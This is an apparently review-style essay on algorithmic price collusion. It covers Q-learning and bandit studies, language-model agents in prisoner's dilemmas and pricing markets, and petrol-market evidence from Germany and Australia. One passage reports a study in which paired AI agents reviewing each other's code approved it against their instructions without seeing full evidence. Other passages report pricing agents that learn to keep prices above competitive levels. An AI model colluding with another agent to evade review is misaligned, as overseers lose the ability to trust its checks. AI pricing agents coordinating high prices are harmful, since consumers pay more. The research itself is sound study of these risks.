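The harder dispute is over what the forced price cut proves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the original pattern, then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level instead. The rival still responded with a low price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, before both returned to their usual prices. Epivent and Lambin had reported this earlier. If the low price were a punishment meant to deter price cuts, there would be no obvious reason for it to follow a price increase, although some equilibria do involve punishment for every departure from the agreed path.

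The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it seems. Once learning stops, each of the 225 states leads to exactly one next state, so prices must eventually settle or repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every state eventually led to the same price or cycle, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs of untrained algorithms with random tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, although they took almost three times as long.

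Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the most profitable strategy against each trained algorithm. A firm that switched to it would have earned 17.5% more on average, even though the standard one-period price cut usually lost money. They conclude that high prices last because neither algorithm ever tries the deviations that would raise its profit.

Their result is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that both algorithms were already playing a best response to each other in about half of the sessions, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier check considered only single departures from the usual strategy, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response. Differences in training explain part of the gap, since the best strategy gained a smaller but still substantial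 10.4% in five pairs trained under the original stopping rule.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had already distinguished genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, where algorithms have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), they replied to earlier critics that the kind of collusion depends on how the algorithms explore. Algorithms that experiment at random learn genuinely collusive strategies, they argued, while the critics' algorithms tried out prices mechanically. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's newer findings challenge this reply because their algorithms did experiment at random.

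To test what an algorithm would bring to a new market, they also paired algorithms that had trained with different partners and kept learning switched off. The collusion index, which they calculate from prices, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In a similar earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, with learning switched on, profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20% before partly recovering. Cooperation that depends on a particular partner is very different from a trigger strategy, which any agent could carry from one partner to the next. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's algorithms faced a program that played the grim trigger and began by cooperating, 77% of them undercut it within four periods and lost its cooperation for good.

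With the same amount of training, the index fell as the number of available prices grew, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50 and 0.23 with 200. More prices mean a larger table, with more cells that the algorithms have hardly tried. People in the laboratory also cooperated less when they could choose from a continuous range of actions.

These criticisms call into question Conjeaud and colleagues' explanation that punishment keeps profits high when algorithms see current prices, but they don't affect the finding that profits stay high. By comparing trained with untrained reactions, Conjeaud and colleagues show that the punishment pattern results from training. However, they forced only price cuts, not price increases, and did not calculate whether a cleverer deviation would be profitable.

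### High prices without observation or punishment

Hiding rivals' prices may not bring prices down if they stay high because no firm tries undercutting. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning can keep prices high in this way. In their model, each firm starts with an estimate of zero for every price and experiments for a limited time, choosing prices with higher estimates more often. If all the firms happen to keep charging the same high price during this phase, their estimates for that price grow while the rest stay at zero. When experimentation ends, they keep charging that price forever, even though no firm has ever punished another.

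The proof shows that this has a positive probability, but it relies on that one lucky sequence, so it doesn't show that the outcome is common. The same argument allows firms to get stuck at the competitive price. The firms in Chica and colleagues' study can see one another's past prices, so some of them may learn a grim trigger instead. An observer who saw only the steady high price couldn't tell which had happened.

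Bandit algorithms use no information about rivals. They track how much profit each price has earned and balance charging the best one against trying others. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, find that deterministic bandit algorithms always learn to collude when they play against copies of themselves. The copies try the same prices at the same time, so neither gets data on what undercutting would earn. When the algorithms include randomness, the outcome depends on how much. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) reports experiments with a wider range of methods, in which high prices lasted only when a few sellers all used Q-learning or all used a bandit algorithm called UCB. Mixing different algorithms quickly brought prices down to the competitive level.

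Those high prices depend on similar software changing prices in step, so random timing or more varied software might prevent them. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) describes a mechanism that needs less coordination. Each firm estimates how its sales respond to its own price, ignoring its competitors, and charges the price that is best under that estimate. Even if the firms experiment independently, their prices start to move together once they act on their estimates. Raising the price then seems to lose few customers, because the rival's price tends to rise at the same time, so each firm concludes that it can charge more. The slow learner in the coercion model made the same mistake, but in that model a faster rival caused it deliberately.

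High prices can arise even when neither seller makes a mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller that commits to a "no-regret" algorithm, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the same rival. A second seller then draws its prices from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the first seller does. If the second seller chooses the distribution well, both earn a substantial share of the monopoly revenue.

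For example, suppose production costs nothing, all customers buy from the cheaper seller, and they will pay at most 1. The second seller sets its price at random, so that the chance of a price of at least p is 0.37/p for any p between 0.37 and 1. The first seller then earns about 0.37 on average at every price in that range, because the higher price exactly offsets the lost sales. A small adjustment to the distribution makes a price near 1 the first seller's best choice. The second seller usually undercuts that price and also earns about 0.37. Customers pay 0.74 on average, although competition would push the price almost to zero. This matches the lower bound of 2/e that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found numerically.

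They also prove that some arrangements of this kind are equilibria, so neither seller could do better by switching to another algorithm. The second seller's prices don't depend on anything it sees, so an overseer could not lower them by delaying or averaging the first seller's prices before the second sees them. Hiding the second seller's prices from the first might not help either, because some no-regret algorithms, such as Exp3, learn only from their own profits.

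## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike a Q-learning algorithm, a language model has been trained on text about price wars and tit-for-tat before it plays its first game, and it can reason in words about how a rival will react. Researchers can therefore test the theory on these agents in games that last a minute or a few hundred rounds. Most of these experiments vary how much the agents see of each other, and only one appears to have varied how quickly they can retaliate.

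### Delayed retaliation

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata adapt the students' continuous-time game for two agents connected through a server. The game lasts 60 seconds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per second. The agents run on GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4. Every second, each agent receives both agents' current actions and scores and a list of the changes made in the last 15 seconds. It then describes its opponent's personality, predicts what cooperating and defecting would bring, and chooses an action. The choice takes effect after a fixed delay of up to 20 seconds. The opponent sees a defection as soon as it takes effect, but any retaliation is subject to the same delay. The prompt mentions the delay and asks the agents only to maximise their own reward.

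With both models, mutual cooperation was highest without a delay, dropped at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. Mutual defection hardly changed. Exploitation, in which one agent defects while the other cooperates, rose as mutual cooperation fell.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the drop to the temptation to defect. One agent in the 5-second condition wrote, "They didn't retaliate against my defection", took this for patience, and defected again. Most agents played something close to tit-for-tat, so one defection set off a chain of retaliation. At 15 or 20 seconds the temptation is even greater, but each reply takes so long that, on this account, chains seldom form.

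The drop in cooperation fits the theory, but the recovery doesn't. A defector earns 2 extra points per second until the opponent's retaliation takes effect, or 2D points after a delay of D seconds. If the opponent then defects for the rest of the game, the defector loses 2 points per second. Defecting therefore raises an agent's total score if it takes effect less than 2D seconds before the end. With a 5-second delay, that is only the last 10 seconds. With a 20-second delay, it is the last 40 seconds. Since no choice takes effect before second 20, even an agent that defects with its first decision loses no points overall. Agents that know how long the game lasts should therefore cooperate least at the longest delay.

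To support their explanation, Nishimoto and colleagues reproduced the U shape with a simple program. At each decision, the program copies its opponent with probability p, and otherwise defects with probability αD. They set p to 0.8 or 0.9 and α to 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows roughly how often two such programs cooperate in the last 20 seconds of a game when p is 0.9 and α is 0.1. Both programs start out cooperating and decide once a second.

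| Delay | Gain before retaliation | Mutual cooperation, 1-minute game | Mutual cooperation, 5-minute game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 100% | 100% |
| 5 seconds | 10 points | 47% | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 20 points | 39% | Under 1% |
| 15 seconds | 30 points | 56% | 2% |
| 20 seconds | 40 points | 66% | 5% |

The recovery almost disappears in the longer game. A one-minute game has time for ten rounds of retaliation with a 5-second delay but only one with a 20-second delay, so at the longest delay it ends before retaliation can spread. Cooperation among the language-model agents may have recovered for the same reason.

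Two features of the experiment make this more likely. Nishimoto and colleagues measured outcomes only in the last 20 seconds. With a 20-second delay, retaliation against a defection that takes effect in that window can't take effect before the game ends. The agents' record of changes also covers only the previous 15 seconds. When retaliation arrives after 20 seconds, the defection that provoked it is no longer in the record, so the agent can't easily connect the two. Students in the continuous-time game showed no such recovery as their subperiods grew longer.

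The sample is also narrow, with ten trials per condition and a single prompted personality that was very agreeable, very anxious and careless. The proposed explanation is partly that agreeable agents return to cooperation soon after defecting, so a less forgiving pair might never recover. For comparison, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used 30 simulations per condition to examine how persona, wording and memory format affect a ten-round prisoner's dilemma.

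The drop at moderate delays is more credible than the recovery, because both the theory and the human experiments predict a drop. The delay experiment used two models from 2025, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody appears to have repeated it with current frontier models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and model generations, so the results may not hold for newer models.

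### How much of the past agents see

The 15-second memory may have affected cooperation in another way, because language models often cooperate more when they remember less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round, and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. The table gives cooperation rates for some of the combinations, including a game in which three agents decide whether to contribute to a common pot.

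| Game and model | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| Common pot, GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 73% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Common pot, Llama-4-Scout-17B | 4% | 90% | 83% | 71% | 65% | 46% |
| Common pot, Llama-3.3-70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the theory predicts, most agents cooperated little when they saw no history. One or two visible rounds are enough to play tit-for-tat. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, although five of the seven models cooperated almost all the time in the prisoner's dilemma once they saw at least one round. The decline departs from the theory, since agents that see every action exactly could ignore the older rounds.

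Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to occasional defections and the retaliation they provoke, which stay in the visible record for dozens of rounds. To test this, they kept 80 rounds visible in a game about trust but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the agents were reacting to the content of the record rather than its length. A short memory therefore helped sustain cooperation by removing old defections from view.

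Newer models may be less sensitive to how much history they see, but the evidence covers only short histories. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it made little difference whether agents saw two, three or four past rounds, or whether the chance of another round was 70% or 90%. Both probabilities are above the 50% needed for the grim trigger to sustain cooperation with the payoffs used, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would stop cooperating below that threshold.

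One recorded decision suggests that language-model agents might misjudge how long a game will last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemini model played a game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 75% chance of ending after each round. The grim trigger can't sustain cooperation here. The model nevertheless produced an argument for cooperating, based on an expected length of four rounds instead of the correct 1.33.

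In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, changing partners affected cooperation far more than the length of the history did. Averaged over four games, agents achieved 59% of the possible gain from cooperation when they kept the same partner, but 23 to 32% when partners changed every round, even though they could see each new partner's record. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record.

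Memory also carries harmful cooperation from one situation to the next. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's code and, against their instructions, approved it without seeing the full evidence. Wiping both agents' memories stopped this in every pair. When only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons given for rewards were deleted, the behavior continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted material.

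### Pricing agents that see less of their rivals

Fish and colleagues began this line of work by placing two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Each agent saw its own notes and up to 100 past periods of both firms' prices. Within 300 periods, the agents charged more than the competitive price. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), Fish and colleagues tested whether fear of retaliation caused the higher prices by resetting finished simulations to an earlier point and adding a worry about price wars to an agent's notes. The agent then charged more.

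The effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using the two original prompts. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs when the prompt stressed long-run profit, but in only 29% when it also mentioned that undercutting a rival can raise sales.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested what happens when one agent can't see its rival's prices. Two patient agents running on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price when both saw everything. When one of them saw only its own prices, sales and profits, the gap fell to 7%. In one typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices charged 1.60 throughout and didn't respond to its rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then settled at 1.55 and took some of the other agent's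 customers. With GPT-5-mini, hiding the prices from one agent reduced the gap by a smaller proportion, from 57% to 42%.

In Keppo and colleagues' theoretical model, patience can't sustain collusion if a rival has no chance of detecting price cuts. Prices may have stayed high in the experiment because demand had no random shocks, so the agent could infer a rival's price cut from its own sales.

Instructions about patience strongly affected the same agents' prices. Two DeepSeek agents told to care only about the current period charged the competitive price, while a patient agent paired with an impatient one raised prices by 10%. This comparison is the closest the pricing experiments come to varying the discount rate, though it covers only the extremes. High prices eventually became harder to sustain as the number of sellers grew. The increase was 36% with three patient agents, 11% with four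 and 3% with five. The number at which coordination fails probably depends on the model and the market, since five GPT-4 firms in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) kept prices above the competitive level.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) began with two Gemini 3 Flash agents that saw all past prices and set a new one each period. The agents charged about as much as a joint monopoly would. Hiding each agent's prices from the other cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half, and so did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary. Doing both reduced the excess further. Shortening the history without summarising it had no such effect. Each condition had only five runs, and prices varied widely between runs.

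The agents' written notes suggest a reason. With full histories and visible prices, the agents discussed the rival's behaviour in 96 to 99% of their notes. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in only 3 to 6%. They had stopped reasoning about retaliation and wrote mostly about which of their own prices had been profitable.

Bichler and colleagues also had the agents make decisions less often. In one version, an agent assigned probabilities to different prices, and a program used them to draw a price in each of the next 50 periods. Combined with hidden prices and summaries, this left only 13% of the excess. But they did not vary the interval between decisions on its own, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from less frequent decisions.

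Hiding prices worked less well when the agents differed. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full history with one that saw only a summary, in a market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. The highest allowed price was 0.36, and competitive prices were at most about 0.11. When both agents could see each other's prices, the price customers paid settled at 0.356. Hiding the rival's prices from the agent with the summary lowered the average to 0.26 and produced recurring price cycles. That agent had learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, and it still earned 71% of the profit. These figures come from single runs. Bichler and colleagues also tested two agents running on the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, which kept prices at or near the maximum, but only with visible prices. No experiment on current frontier models appears to have varied what pricing agents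 see.

### Talking before playing

Pricing agents in these experiments could communicate only through their prices. Conversation can replace much of the repeated observation that cooperation otherwise requires. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas against GPT-5.2, with an 80% chance of another round each time. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with a single conversation before the game, and 85% with a conversation before every round. The sessions without chat took place at a different university, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

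The AI began by cooperating in about nine out of ten games or more in every condition, so the conversation changed people's behavior, not the AI's. Repeated play made cooperation possible even without chat, but many people did not trust the AI enough to start cooperating. Once a game was under way, the AI rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation for further conversations to restore. In an earlier experiment between people, by contrast, talking before every round raised cooperation more than talking once.

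Conversation may increase cooperation less between two language models that are already inclined to cooperate. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models that could exchange messages cooperated in 89 to 95% of decisions over 15 rounds. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the models had no information about when the game would end. The experiment did not include a version without messages for comparison.

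The players in both experiments saw each other's actions exactly. No published experiment appears to have given language-model agents noisy signals at different speeds, so nobody knows whether their cooperation would peak at an intermediate speed or whether they would use delayed reports better than the students did.

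## Markets where firms gained speed or a closer view of rivals

Firms that buy faster pricing software usually also get better data on their rivals and better forecasts of demand, and any of these can raise profits. Economists studying real markets therefore have to work out which of the three changed prices. The most detailed evidence comes from German petrol stations, where margins in small local markets rose only if every station adopted the software. In markets where firms gained a closer view of each other's prices, the effect depended largely on whether buyers also gained a closer view of them.

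### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public database within a minute, so rivals could already follow each other's prices closely when automated pricing software became widely available in 2017. The software mainly changed how quickly and how well a station could use the information. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the database to study how adoption affected margins (the retail price minus tax and the wholesale price).

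Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use such software, so the team inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. In a working-paper version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) tracked the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time a station took to respond to a rival. They found the week in which each measure changed most sharply, and counted the station as an adopter if at least two of the three changes came within four weeks of each other. About 3,300 of the 16,000 stations met this test, more than half of them in the spring or summer of 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023) explain in a summary that the final version replaced the size of price changes with two other measures, the station's responses to crude oil prices and to local weather. That version again classified about 20% of stations as adopters.

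Stations that adopted tended to be in denser areas and to face more competitors, so simply comparing them with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption using an instrumental variable, the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can encourage adoption by subsidising equipment and training, but its national policy shouldn't depend on conditions at one station. The table gives the resulting estimates from the 2021 version of the paper.

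| Where the software was adopted | Change in average margin, per litre |
|---|---|
| All adopting stations | +0.8 cents (9%) |
| Stations with no competitor in their postcode | +0.3 cents, not significant |
| Stations with competitors in their postcode | +0.9 cents (11%) |
| Two-station markets, one station adopts | −0.8 cents, not significant |
| Two-station markets, both stations adopt | +3.2 cents (38%) |

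In the final version, according to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised margins by about 15% overall and by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations if all of them adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors put the increase in two-station markets at 28%. The size of this effect is uncertain. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets ended up with two adopters, and the 95% confidence interval around the 38% estimate runs from about 10% to 66%.

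Better demand forecasts should help stations without competitors as much as any others, so a gain only at stations with rivals would show that the software changed competition. The 2021 estimate for lone stations is too imprecise to establish this, since it is compatible with a gain of more than a cent. The highest prices at lone stations also fell by 1.2 cents after adoption, so the software probably changed pricing in ways unrelated to rivals. The difference between one station adopting and both adopting is stronger evidence that competition changed. A station with better forecasts should earn more whether or not its rival has them, yet average margins rose only when both stations adopted.

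Their behaviour also changed as theories of collusion predict. When both stations adopted, the probability that one would cut its price within five minutes of a cut by the other rose by 18 percentage points, but responses to price increases did not become more common. In markets without adopters, the station that was usually more expensive undercut the other on about 10% of days, and this almost stopped after both adopted. Part of the increase in fast responses could come from the definition of adoption, which includes response time. The increase in margins does not have this problem, because Assad and colleagues found it again when they identified adopters only by measures that don't involve a rival.

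Among stations whose response time changed sharply, the mean fell only from 64 to 54 minutes. By the threshold for perfect monitoring, two sellers at ordinary interest rates could collude even if they took years to react, so a ten-minute reduction can't have made collusion possible. If the software did lead to collusion, it more likely helped stations reach an arrangement that was already possible, for instance by following price cuts more reliably than staff had.

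### A year before margins rose

In two-station markets, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last estimate is significant at the 5% level. Assad and colleagues take the delay as evidence that the algorithms gradually learned to collude, as Calvano and colleagues' simulated algorithms did. They argue that if the software had simply failed to learn how to compete, margins would have been high from the start and then fallen.

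Simulated algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn, while stations whose repricing became more frequent changed their prices about nine times a day, or some 3,300 times a year. The commercial software would have had to learn far more efficiently, or from data gathered elsewhere. Vendors reveal little about their methods, but the Danish company a2i Systems has published an outline in which a neural network learns how prices, traffic and other conditions affect a station's results. Assad and colleagues found no mention in it of experimenting with prices, which Q-learning needs to discover collusion. German stations may not even have used this product. A trade magazine reported that it was available in Germany, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active there.

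A brand's managers could also have done some of the learning by adjusting the software's settings after seeing the results. Or two neighbouring stations may have bought from the same vendor, whose software could have coordinated their prices directly. The price data can't distinguish these possibilities from two independent algorithms that learned to punish each other.

The result also depends on the instrument being valid, because adoption had a negligible effect on margins when Assad and colleagues compared adopters with non-adopters. The instrument is valid only if a brand's adoption affects a station's margin solely through that station's own adoption. If headquarters introduced the software together with a new pricing policy, the software's estimated effect would include the effect of the policy. The team obtained similar results for individual stations with a second instrument, the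 quality of local broadband, but they could not repeat the check on the largest effect because their broadband data did not distinguish between stations in the same postcode.

In 2015, before this software arrived in Germany, Shell promised its loyalty-card holders there that each of its stations would automatically match the lowest price among the ten nearest stations within 30 minutes. Assad and colleagues cite two studies that found a rapid increase in average petrol prices afterwards. This fits the theoretical result that a firm that commits to matching its rival's price can raise both firms' prices. Assad and colleagues still found the later increase in margins when they left out markets with Shell stations.

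### Online retailers with different repricing intervals

The two-station markets where only one station adopted the software also test the effect of unequal speed. In Brown and MacKay's model, when one firm reprices faster than its rival, both firms' prices rise without collusion. Assad and colleagues found no significant change in margins at stations whose rival had adopted the software, and concluded that the model did not apply to German petrol. However, they did not measure the difference in speed in each market, and a ten-minute improvement may have been too small to matter.

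Brown and MacKay's own evidence comes from five large US online retailers whose pricing speeds differ much more. The researchers collected the retailers' hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs from April 2018 to October 2019. Each retailer charged the same online price across the country, though prices in its shops could differ.

| Retailer | When it changes prices | Products repriced on an average day | Price of the same product compared with retailer A |
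|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | 37% | – |
| B | At any hour | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, between 3 and 6 a.m. | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

The fast retailers responded to the slow ones. In the three days after retailer D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for the product 13% more often than usual, and B 34% more often. Brown and MacKay compared these weeks with weeks in which D had the same opportunity but left the price alone. A and B did not start making extra changes before D changed its price, which makes it less likely that all three were reacting to the same change in costs or demand.

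Even the fast retailers often took two or three days to respond. If a rival reprices weekly, their response is then in place for 60 to 70% of the week. In the earlier numerical example, that was enough for a firm with full commitment to hold prices near the cartel level. Retailers that can reprice within the hour evidently don't need to do so to have a large advantage over a weekly rival.

Anyone can read the prices on all five websites, so the retailers differ in how quickly they use the information rather than in how much they can see. This makes the data better suited to studying speed than data from most markets. The ranking of prices also fits the model, in which the faster firm undercuts the slower one. But the ranking covers only five firms, none of which changed its speed during the study. Retailer A sells about three times as many of these products as the others, and four of the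 five have large chains of shops. A retailer with lower costs or more price-sensitive customers might both charge less and invest more in software.

To estimate how much unequal speed contributes, Brown and MacKay fitted a version of their model to the retailers' average prices and market shares, then calculated what would happen if all five set their prices simultaneously. By this calculation, unequal technology raises average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowers consumer surplus by 4%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how the firms compete, since no retailer in the data switched to simultaneous pricing.

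### A private price-sharing platform in Melbourne

From at least 2000, Australia's major petrol chains sent the price at each of their stations, generally every 15 minutes, to a platform run by the data company Informed Sources. In return, each chain could see all the others' prices. Consumers could get data only twice a day and with geographic restrictions. *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) describes the arrangement. It was written by four economists with inside knowledge of the legal case that followed, three of them retained by the competition regulator and one by a petrol retailer.

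Petrol prices in Australian cities move in cycles. Retailers undercut each other a little at a time until margins are low, then raise prices sharply and start again. The increase is difficult because the first chain to raise its prices loses customers until the others follow.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports on a study by the economist David Byrne that followed this process in Melbourne from 2007 to 2013. At first, prices jumped every Wednesday. Coles and BP raised theirs first and let smaller rivals, particularly Woolworths, wait a few hours. The extra customers Woolworths won during the delay were an unspoken reward for joining the increase. When Woolworths held out for a longer delay, the dominant retailer stopped cooperating and at one point charged less than the wholesale price for four weeks. The dispute made pricing unstable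 for about 18 months, during which the day of the increase moved from Wednesday through the rest of the week to Monday.

Over roughly five years, the retailers settled on a different pattern. The leader raised prices at a few stations, waited for its competitors to match them, and then extended the increase over several days. Margins at the bottom of the cycle stayed close to zero, so a smaller chain gained little by not matching the increase. Average margins ended about 30% higher than at the start of the period.

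Most theory treats the platform mainly as a monitoring tool that lets a retailer quickly see when a rival breaks an agreement. Byrne and colleagues emphasise that it also lets retailers propose new prices while losing fewer sales. If a retailer raises its price at a busy city-centre station, rivals notice immediately, but so do drivers, who go elsewhere. At a quiet suburban station it loses fewer sales, but without the platform its rivals might not notice for hours, or might pretend not to have noticed. With the platform, the retailer can briefly raise the price at one suburban station and know that every rival has seen it. A rival can accept by raising the price at one of its own remote stations to the same level. Because the detailed Melbourne data are private, Byrne and colleagues illustrate such signals with prices from FuelCheck, a separate Australian platform with similar features.

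Petrol cartels elsewhere coordinated price increases by telephone. According to UNSW BusinessThink, retailers in Quebec made up to 65 calls in a day to arrange one increase, and Australian cartels in the 1990s needed 40 to 45. The Melbourne retailers apparently achieved a similar result through prices alone. This may help explain why free text mattered so much in the laboratory, where groups had no equally clear way to make a proposal. It also suggests that sellers can coordinate without language if they can send signals at little cost for long enough.

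Retailers had been using the platform for years before 2007, so the 30% increase reflects how sellers who already had a close view of each other learned to coordinate better, not the effect of gaining that view. The study also cannot separate the effect of detail from that of speed, because the platform supplied both station-level prices and updates every 15 minutes. Better demand forecasting is a less plausible explanation here than in Germany, since the bargaining is visible in the order and timing of the price increases. Staff made these decisions, so the study provides little evidence about how quickly algorithms would have reached the same arrangement. The regulator's case ended in 2015 with a settlement that changed who could see the data.

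### Prices published for everyone

Governments have also required sellers to publish their prices, usually to help buyers find the cheapest seller, with mixed results. Montag recounts in an article on price transparency that disclosure raised the price of ready-mix concrete in Denmark and that the policy was short-lived. The study behind this example, by Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), is the standard warning that published prices can help sellers detect secret discounts. Luco (2019) found that petrol margins in Chile rose after the government opened a price platform, and Byrne and colleagues note that they rose most where few consumers used it.

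In Israel, by contrast, Ater and Rigbi (2018) found in *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices* that supermarket prices fell by 4 to 5% after chains had to publish them online. Prices declined as more shoppers used comparison websites, and media coverage encouraged chains to charge less.

Germany's fuel price database, which Assad and colleagues later used, also lowered prices when it opened in September 2013. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with stations in France, where policy did not change at the time. For German prices before the database existed, they used 20.5 million reports that drivers sent to a smartphone app. They estimate that disclosure lowered petrol prices by 2.7% and diesel prices by 1.8%. Montag's article puts the fall at four to six cents a litre for petrol and two to four for diesel,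 which is large compared with a typical margin of about ten cents. The effect was strongest in the first five months and then settled at 1 to 2% for both fuels.

Sellers learned little from this reform because the large oil companies already required their stations to check local competitors' prices several times a day. Drivers learned much more. Anybody could build an app with the data, and within a year 44 websites and app developers were offering the prices. Petrol prices fell further than diesel prices, which supports the explanation that prices fell because drivers were better informed. The same stations sell both fuels, but diesel drivers cover about twice the distance, so they had more reason to know the prices before the reform and less to learn from it. Prices also dropped again where local radio stations began to announce the cheapest fuel.

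The latest version, *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026), concludes that disclosure works best when buyers know little beforehand, there are many sellers, and publicity campaigns accompany the policy. The German estimates isolate the effect of better-informed buyers fairly well. The evidence from Denmark and Chile is less clear, because disclosure there could inform buyers and sellers at once, and economists rely mainly on the rise in prices to infer that it helped sellers collude.

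### Why it matters who uses the data

Montag and colleagues explain the benefit to buyers with a model of competing sellers. A share φ of buyers know every price and go to the cheapest seller. The rest visit one seller at random and buy if the price is no higher than υ, the most they are willing to pay. With N sellers, each expects a profit of υ(1 − φ)/N per buyer in the market. Sellers have no production costs, so the average price buyers pay equals the sum of these profits, υ(1 − φ).

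Suppose an app reaches half of all buyers at random. If 20% were already informed, the share rises to 60% and the average price falls from 0.8υ to 0.4υ. If 60% were already informed, the share rises only to 80% and the price falls from 0.4υ to 0.2υ. Disclosure should therefore help most in markets where few buyers are already informed.

This model leaves out the way disclosure can do harm, because its sellers already see one another's prices and never punish a price cut. The earlier threshold, rt ≤ ln(1 + π/g), accounts for that harm. If all N sellers charge υ and one slightly undercuts the rest, it gains the informed buyers who would have gone elsewhere, for an extra profit g of φυ(1 − 1/N). Collusion gives each seller π = φυ/N more than competition would. The share of informed buyers cancels out, so π/g is 1/(N − 1), as in the base case with identical sellers.

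Informed buyers thus increase the gain from cheating and the loss from a return to competition by the same proportion. In this model, disclosure lowers prices if the sellers are competing, but buyers who use it cannot break up collusion that already works. Sellers who use it can detect price cuts sooner, which shortens t and makes collusion easier to sustain. The outcome therefore depends on what each side already knew. Disclosure revealed secret discounts to Danish concrete producers, while German petrol stations had little left to learn about their rivals.

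Publishing prices can still harm well-informed buyers, because sellers may later find better ways to use the same data. German drivers gained from the database in 2013, when it began a long-run price fall of 1 to 2%, or roughly 1.5 to 3 cents a litre. From 2017, the database also supplied pricing software with almost perfect data on every rival's prices. Assad and colleagues estimate that prices rose by 4 cents in two-station markets where both stations adopted the software, enough to cancel the earlier gain.

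## Markets where a regulator reduced speed or visibility

Regulators have sometimes slowed sellers' reactions or limited what sellers could see of one another. In the two recent cases with the best data, petrol margins rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect if quick reactions and detailed information keep prices high. The measures differed in what they changed, and some changed several things at once.

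| Intervention | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Informed Sources settlement, Australia, 2016 | Symmetry, because one chain lost its fast view of four rivals. They still saw that chain, but with a longer observation lag | How often each chain could reprice |
| Noon rule, Germany, 2026 | Period of fixed action, for price increases only, and the synchrony of increases | Observation lag, granularity, and the speed of price cuts |
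| FuelWatch, Western Australia, since 2001 | Period of fixed action in both directions, and synchrony | Symmetry between sellers |
| End of near-real-time offer reports, Alberta, 2017 | Observation lag | How often generators could change their offers |

### One petrol chain loses its view of the others

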